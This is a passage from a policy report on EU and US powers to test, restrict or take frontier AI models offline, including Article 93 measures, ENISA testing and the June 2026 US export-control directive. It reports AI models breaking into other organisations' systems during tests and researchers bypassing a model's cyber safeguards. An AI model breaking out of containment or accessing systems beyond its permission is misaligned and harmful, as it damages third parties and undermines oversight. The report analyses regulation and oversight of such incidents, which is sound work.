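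It is unclear whether the Commission could impose embedded evaluation on an unwilling developer. Article 92 provides for access to a model, and the implementing regulation extends that access to the systems around the model, but neither mentions interviews with staff. A developer might also argue that a permanent presence goes beyond what any one evaluation requires. For now, embedded evaluation seems to depend on developers' consent.

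### The EU cybersecurity agency's tests

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has tested frontier models without using Article 92. In September 2026 Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that had been available only to approved partners since June. The Commission said this followed "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

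ENISA started testing Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic promised access, and still could not access the newer version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The Commission could not have compelled access for most of those three months, because its enforcement powers began only in August. A formal request under Article 92 would now come with a deadline.

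Officials do not need anyone's permission to test a model whose weights are public. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. The agencies can study the weights directly, but they can see the developer's training records and internal test results only if the developer supplies them.

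### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US government tests frontier models only with their developers' agreement. On 3 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models, a White House official said the administration had finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The official did not explain how the government would measure performance or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework the following month. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much access the developers agreed to give, or whether the government may test a model before its release.

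On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that they include independent audits and stronger internal controls. In early December the White House announced that developers would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

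The developers will hire their own auditors. These auditors may be rigorous, but any who depend on a developer for future work have a reason to avoid conflict with it. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission appoints the experts and decides what access to demand.

A developer that declines the federal tests does not appear to face a penalty, since the tests are voluntary and the government has published no terms that set one. Developers might still hesitate to refuse, because the government had used export controls to order a model offline two months before it finalised the tests. A developer that refuses access requested under Article 92 can be fined.

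## Ordering a model to be changed, restricted or withdrawn in the European Union

Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but somebody then has to act on the result. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request three kinds of measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate":

- compliance measures, which make the developer meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54
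- mitigation measures, which reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed
- market measures, which restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 93.

### What the Commission must show

Compliance measures are the easiest to justify. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If a developer has published no training summary, the Commission can point to the missing document. The Commission may well first use Article 93 in such a case, since it has long argued with developers about these summaries.

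Compliance measures do not cover Article 55, although it contains the duties that matter most for safety: testing the model, reducing systemic risk, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights. If a developer failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could fine it but could not use a compliance measure to make it file the report. Lawmakers may have left Article 55 out on purpose, because reducing a systemic risk takes technical judgement and they wanted an evaluation first, but that doesn't explain why they also left out reporting.

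Mitigation measures require an evaluation under Article 92 that has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Act does not define the phrase, but "serious" presumably refers to the possible harm and "substantiated" to the evidence, so a test result that other evaluators could reproduce should count for more than a news story. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to the products built on the model.

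Under this condition, a real incident does not count as an evaluation, however well documented it is. The Commission could hold hundreds of pages about the Hugging Face break-in and still have to evaluate an OpenAI model before requesting mitigation. But the Act sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so a short one aimed at a single risk might be enough.

Containment during testing is an obvious subject for a mitigation measure. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first information requests included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

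### Whether a restriction needs an evaluation first

Article 93 sets no condition on market measures beyond "necessary and appropriate". Lawmakers required an evaluation in the line on mitigation but did not repeat the requirement in the next line, on market measures. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also mentions "identified systemic risks" only in connection with mitigation. A practical reason for reading the Act this way is that, if every restriction required an evaluation, a developer could delay restrictions by refusing to let evaluators in.

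On the other hand, it would be strange if the Commission had to evaluate a model before asking for a better safety filter but could take the same model off the market without evaluating it. A developer could argue that market measures are the last step in a sequence, and that the Commission cannot know a recall is necessary until it has tried the earlier steps.

The literal reading is stronger, but the Commission would still want an evaluation in most cases, because it might have to convince a court that the restriction was necessary. The main exceptions would be emergencies and cases where the developer blocks access.

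### Why a "request" is close to an order

A request under Article 93 of the AI Act is in effect an order, because *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, allows fines for developers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to *Recital 169*, as published by Mishcon de Reya.

However, the Commission cannot carry out the order itself. Article 93 gives it no power to switch off a developer's servers, so it relies on the developer to comply and can threaten a fine if the developer does not.

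Developers also have procedural rights borrowed from Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers ordinary products. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must also give the developer at least 10 working days to comment beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent.

### How a developer's promises become binding

A developer can try to avoid an order by proposing its own remedy. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue and explain its concerns. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may by decision make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

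OpenAI could promise, for instance, to monitor written reasoning during every test of hacking ability, a safeguard that was missing in July. Lawyers disagree about how much the Commission can order for internal testing. A commitment like this could be especially useful there, because OpenAI would find it harder to challenge a rule it had proposed itself.

Christoph compares the mechanism to EU competition law, which lets companies offer to change their behaviour and so end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. In 2009, for example, Microsoft agreed to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. It then left the screen out of a Windows 7 update for more than a year, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

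In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the commitments a company proposes and give outsiders at least a month to comment. Article 93 of the AI Act requires no consultation, so independent researchers might have no chance to point out that a promised safeguard is easy to defeat.

The penalty for breaking a commitment is also less certain. Competition law expressly allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover for breaking one. Article 101 of the AI Act covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a developer could argue that it offered the commitment without the European Commission requesting it. The Commission would probably reply that the commitment became an obligation under the Act once a decision made it binding. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can at least reopen a closed case if a developer breaks its commitments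 or the systemic risk changes significantly.

Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them. A useful commitment would specify something an outsider can check, such as which tests the company will monitor and how soon someone must review an alert.

### From first concern to restriction

An official who followed the whole sequence would need different evidence at each step. No rule sets how long the steps take, so the times below are estimates.

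| Step | What the Commission needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Informal technical dialogue | A developer willing to talk | Continuous |
| Request for information | A question that is necessary for assessing compliance | About two months, including study of the replies |
| Evaluation | Gaps in the information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Two to four months |
| Structured dialogue (optional) | A concern specific enough for the developer to answer | One to two months |
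| Mitigation measure | Serious and substantiated concern arising from the evaluation | At least two weeks for the developer's comments |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Evidence that milder measures would not be enough | At least two weeks for the developer's comments |

On these figures, going straight from the structured dialogue to a restriction would take an official roughly six to nine months. Trying mitigation first would take longer, because the developer would have to make the changes and evaluators would have to test them.

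The estimate for information requests is based on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing their replies two months after sending them questions in October. Evaluations are harder to predict because the AI Office has not publicly carried one out. Staffing will limit how many it can run at once. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect.

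The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, offers a precedent. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of its rules for these platforms taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing the Act was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience from competition cases.

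Six to nine months is a long time for a frontier model, so a slow investigation could end with an order against a model that few people still use. By September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, ENISA was already testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission can skip steps, and it need not wait for formal proceedings, which concern fines. It could therefore restrict an OpenAI or Anthropic model without first opening the proceedings that Bloomberg expects.

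Whichever route it takes, the Commission must satisfy the EU's general proportionality test. A measure must be able to reduce the danger, be no stricter than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit.

Suppose a released model keeps breaking into other companies' computers when customers use it as an agent. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed its safety problems. If that stopped the break-ins, the Commission could hardly justify withdrawing the whole model, because customers could still use it to summarise documents or translate text. The Commission would have a much stronger case for withdrawal if evaluators showed that the model got around the restriction.

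### The urgent procedure

The EU's urgent procedure is in the implementing regulation, not in Article 93. The Commission may order interim measures, such as preventing a developer from making a model available on the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach the Commission has not yet fully investigated. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the consultation draft already contained this power.

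The Commission could probably issue an order within days if the evidence were clear. It would not have to complete an evaluation first, and the market surveillance rules allow an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases.

The procedure still requires a suspected breach, so danger alone is not enough. If a developer had met all its duties and researchers then found a dangerous ability that nobody could have foreseen, the Commission would have trouble using the procedure. It could argue that the developer broke Article 55 by failing to reduce the risk after learning of it, or it could request a market measure under Article 93, which does not depend on a breach.

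The regulation also provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings". Read literally, this means the Commission could no longer use the urgent procedure against a developer once it opened a formal case over the same conduct. The drafters probably meant that the Commission need not wait for a formal case, but a developer's lawyers would argue for the literal reading.

A developer could also challenge the procedure itself. The AI Act authorises the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but a power to block a model arguably goes beyond such rules. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, lawmakers put interim measures in the main legislation. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly.

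### What the terms mean for a model

Article 93 refers to the withdrawal and recall of models, but the Act defines those terms only for AI systems. Article 3 defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall aims to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. The Act does not define restriction, which could include limiting a model to certain customers or uses.

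Courts would probably apply the same meanings to models, since Article 93 would make little sense otherwise. The definition of "making available on the market" already covers models, whether or not the developer charges for them. The steps each measure would require depend on how the developer distributes the model.

A model that runs on the developer's own servers is the simplest to control. The developer could block access from the EU, limit the model to approved customers or turn off its ability to act as an agent. The difference between withdrawal and recall is less clear for a model supplied this way. If every answer the model gives counts as a new supply, a withdrawal shuts the service down for everyone in the EU. If a subscription counts as one supply, a withdrawal stops new sign-ups, and the Commission needs a recall to cut off existing customers. To avoid this argument, the Commission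 should describe exactly what it wants the developer to switch off.

Even a complete shutdown in the EU would leave the model running elsewhere. Some European users would reach it by connecting through another country, and an agent running on a server in California could still attack a company in Vienna.

An order to a developer also affects firms that have built its model into their products. A hospital's transcription service might stop working overnight because its supplier relied on the withdrawn model. Cornelißen advises software teams to design products that can switch models by changing a setting, and to plan a fallback with a second supplier or a model they host themselves. If the danger allowed it, the Commission could reduce the disruption by stopping new sales at once and giving existing customers a few weeks to move.

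If a firm keeps a licensed copy of the weights on its own computers, the developer can tell the firm to delete the copy, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the firm unless the firm also counts as a developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm becomes the developer of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission would then have to send that firm a separate request.

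Withdrawing a model whose weights are public would mean taking down the developer's download page and asking hosting sites to remove their copies. A recall would achieve much less, because the developer can't disable copies on other people's computers and, under a common open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, can't revoke the right to use them. But the Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming" at return or disablement, so a developer could comply by warning its users and removing every copy it controlled, even if thousands of other copies survived. The Commission would do better to act before a developer publishes the weights, if it learns of the danger in time.

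### Models still in testing

Orders to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market are least useful against the kind of model that caused most of the damage in July. OpenAI's research model was not for sale in the EU, so there was nothing to withdraw. According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

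The Commission told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That would make it easier to demand safer testing. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the publication that the AI Act is "product legislation" built around placing products on the market, and that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

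Pandit raised another difficulty, which also affects released models. A developer can respond to a restriction by saying that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and switched to another, which may have the same weakness. For incidents during testing, a binding commitment about how the company contains and monitors its agents would be more useful than an order against one model, because it could also cover the next model.

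### The threat of a recall and the calls to use it

The Commission warned on 11 September 2026 that it could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", after a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents at its daily press briefing. Regnier, the spokesman, added that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents, and judged a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

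Regnier described the Commission's powers but did not announce a plan to use them. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, a fact it would have to establish before a recall. The following week, a journalist asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. A spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

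The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for the "full escalation ladder", including removal from the market, in their open letter to the European Council, which consists of the member states' leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also signed the letter, as did the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically during the year because the latest models had gained dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European computers.

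The letter is persuasive about evaluations, which the AI Office could begin without first deciding whether a model is dangerous. The case for removing models from the market is weaker so far, because the best-documented break-ins happened during companies' own tests and nobody has published an EU evaluation showing that a released model needs to be withdrawn.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the necessary legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Political backing for an order against a leading American model could provoke a similar response.

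By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a measure under Article 93 against any developer or made any developer's commitments binding.

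## Ordering a model offline in the United States: the June 2026 export-control directive

Unlike the European Commission, the US government has no AI-specific law that lets it take a model off the market. But on 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two frontier models worldwide within hours.

### What federal law offered

Before 2026, the federal government had only compelled frontier developers to provide information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order included no procedure for halting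 a model that did badly on those tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

Export controls can stop a transaction altogether, but in AI the Commerce Department had applied them mostly to chips. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration extended them to the weights of some advanced models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on frontier releases, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days later the government issued the compulsory export-control directive.

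### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

*A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with officials and argued that the bypass was narrow.

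Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

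Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the same bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

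Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of testing, added that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

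Anthropic's account is more specific, and the government has not published evidence against it. But the company was judging its own product, and officials could reasonably fear that a single narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. They were presumably worried about the underlying model, which Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

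### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), this allowed more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use the model. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first because the government could approve its users one by one.

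The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the company passed those requests to an older model.

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

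- to give officials early access to models that advance national security capabilities, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
- to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation

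Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which ones the government demanded. Its announcement mentions no penalty for breaking them, so they also differ from the commitments that the Commission can make binding under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. The company still has a strong reason to keep its commitments, since the department could send another letter.

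### The legal basis of the letter

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

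Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed US rules on exports. It allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service, or be put to military intelligence use, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the provision covers only certain countries, and the order also applied to users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada or a bank in Japan.

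The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits a worldwide order better because it isn't tied to a list of countries. However, the act sets out a process for identifying those technologies, which involves several agencies and public notice. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

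The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada. The rule does not treat U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic therefore had to shut out some of its own researchers, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these could include people it needed to fix the problem.

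### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A user who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release is "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

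The bureau had also taken this view of online software, concluding in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the bureau still had them on its website in June.

Congress seems to have shared this understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have little purpose if the Commerce Department already had that power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

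The department could reply that access to a model can amount to access to its technology, because a competitor can use the model's answers to copy some of its abilities. In this process, called distillation, the competitor sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues, by comparison with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as a deemed export.

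Rozenshtein suggests that the government could better argue that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software could meet the definition, and the user plainly receives it. But this argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, and most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To defend a ban on all use by foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which is the factual question the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

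The order probably had a sound legal basis where it covered foreign employees with access to the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. The objections to applying it to ordinary customers are stronger than the replies to them.

Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the main defence, that users never receive the model.

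### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

Anthropic negotiated over the directive and did not sue. The challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington, DC (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

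Legion mainly argues that the department exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) explains. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions law protects from government control. The second argument would help only if the order depended on the sanctions law, which Lutnick did not cite.

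Such cases are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A judge can't cancel an order merely because the department reasoned badly or ignored evidence. The challenger has to show that the order is unconstitutional or plainly outside the department's powers. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this standard when it refused to suspend the export blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. The bureau's own published opinions support Legion's reading of "export", so Legion has a better argument than most challengers.

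No court was known to have ruled on the directive by early December 2026. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that the department might impose the same controls again without warning. If the court agrees with the government, the department will still have a power that no court has approved or rejected.

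### How well the directive worked as a restriction

The models went offline three days after their release and about a day after Jassy's warning. The EU's ordinary route to a restriction, under Article 93, would probably take months. Its urgent procedure could be nearly as quick as the US directive, but only against a suspected breach, whereas Lutnick did not have to show that Anthropic had broken any rule.

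Anthropic had little warning. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. White House officials told Politico that they had first spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Both accounts could be true if the company counted from the formal demand and the officials included the earlier phone calls. Either way, Anthropic had far less time to respond than the EU's ordinary procedure gives a developer.

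The lack of published reasons is harder to defend. The need to act quickly might justify a short explanation on the first evening, but it doesn't explain why the department gave no detailed account during the following two weeks. Other developers could not tell whether their models would be next. The four House members asked what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

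Without a published explanation of the technical risk, it was also harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", objecting to their use in mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, while Sacks denied any connection to the earlier dispute. In August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on its decision to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked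 that court to reconsider. These rulings concern a different order and do not show why Lutnick acted.

The order was also poorly matched to the risk, which was that someone would use Fable 5 for a cyberattack. Nationality is a poor guide to who might do that. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using the model, while a British hospital could not. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left the bypass open to every user in the United States. It protected against misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written.

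A narrower order could have required Anthropic to disable Fable 5's help with computer security until it fixed the bypass. Export law gave the department no obvious way to demand that, since a licence requirement controls who receives an item, not how it works. The department could still offer to lift the requirement in exchange for such a change, which is roughly what happened.

The effects spread beyond Anthropic. An official told Axios that any future model that exceeded Mythos's abilities would have to go through the government before release, according to Nolan. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode, as quoted in Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export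 controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed a similar process in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessments of a model's risks and protection against political favouritism. When the controls ended, Anthropic asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

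The company has an interest in making this criticism, since it lost customers because of the order while its competitors kept selling. But people with no stake in its sales have made the same criticism. Rozenshtein, a law professor who considered the legal basis at least plausible, concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch models on and off.

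### Three bills that would let the government block a model

By December 2026 members of Congress had made three main proposals for such a process. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

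The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict them, even when only the developer used them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It gives developers the fewest instructions of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.

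Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The government could block a model by withholding approval, so the developer would bear the burden of any delay. Independent organisations would do the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, in which developers show their strongest models to officials before release.

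The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research.

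| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a developer must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| How the government could block a model | An order against a dangerous model | Withholding approval | Blocking release, or an emergency order to halt |

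Checks before release might not have prevented the dispute in June. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch, but Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days. A government can act on such a discovery only if it has a power that applies after release, such as the emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act. Unlike an export licence, such an order could apply to every user, regardless of nationality.

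Power over internal use would matter for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both cover internal use. Export controls restrict internal use only by a company's foreign employees, so a developer could comply by giving the work to Americans.

The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. During that time, the government could halt a model without having the new standards or evaluators to assess it, so some of the problems with the June directive would remain.

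Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a separate bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until such a bill becomes law, an official who wants to stop a frontier model quickly will probably have to use export controls again.

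## Fines and court procedure when a developer refuses

When a developer refuses a demand, the authority mainly relies on fines. The European Commission can impose a fine itself, and the developer must go to court to challenge it. An American state usually has to go to court to obtain a fine.

### Four grounds for an EU fine

Article 101, as published by the European Commission, allows a fine when a developer of a general-purpose AI model intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

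- breaks a rule of the Act that applies to it, such as the duty to report serious incidents
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine for all four is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. If the maximum for refusing were lower, a developer that had broken a serious rule might do better to withhold the evidence and pay the smaller fine.

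Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The EU sets higher ceilings in its data protection law (4 percent) and the Digital Services Act (6 percent).

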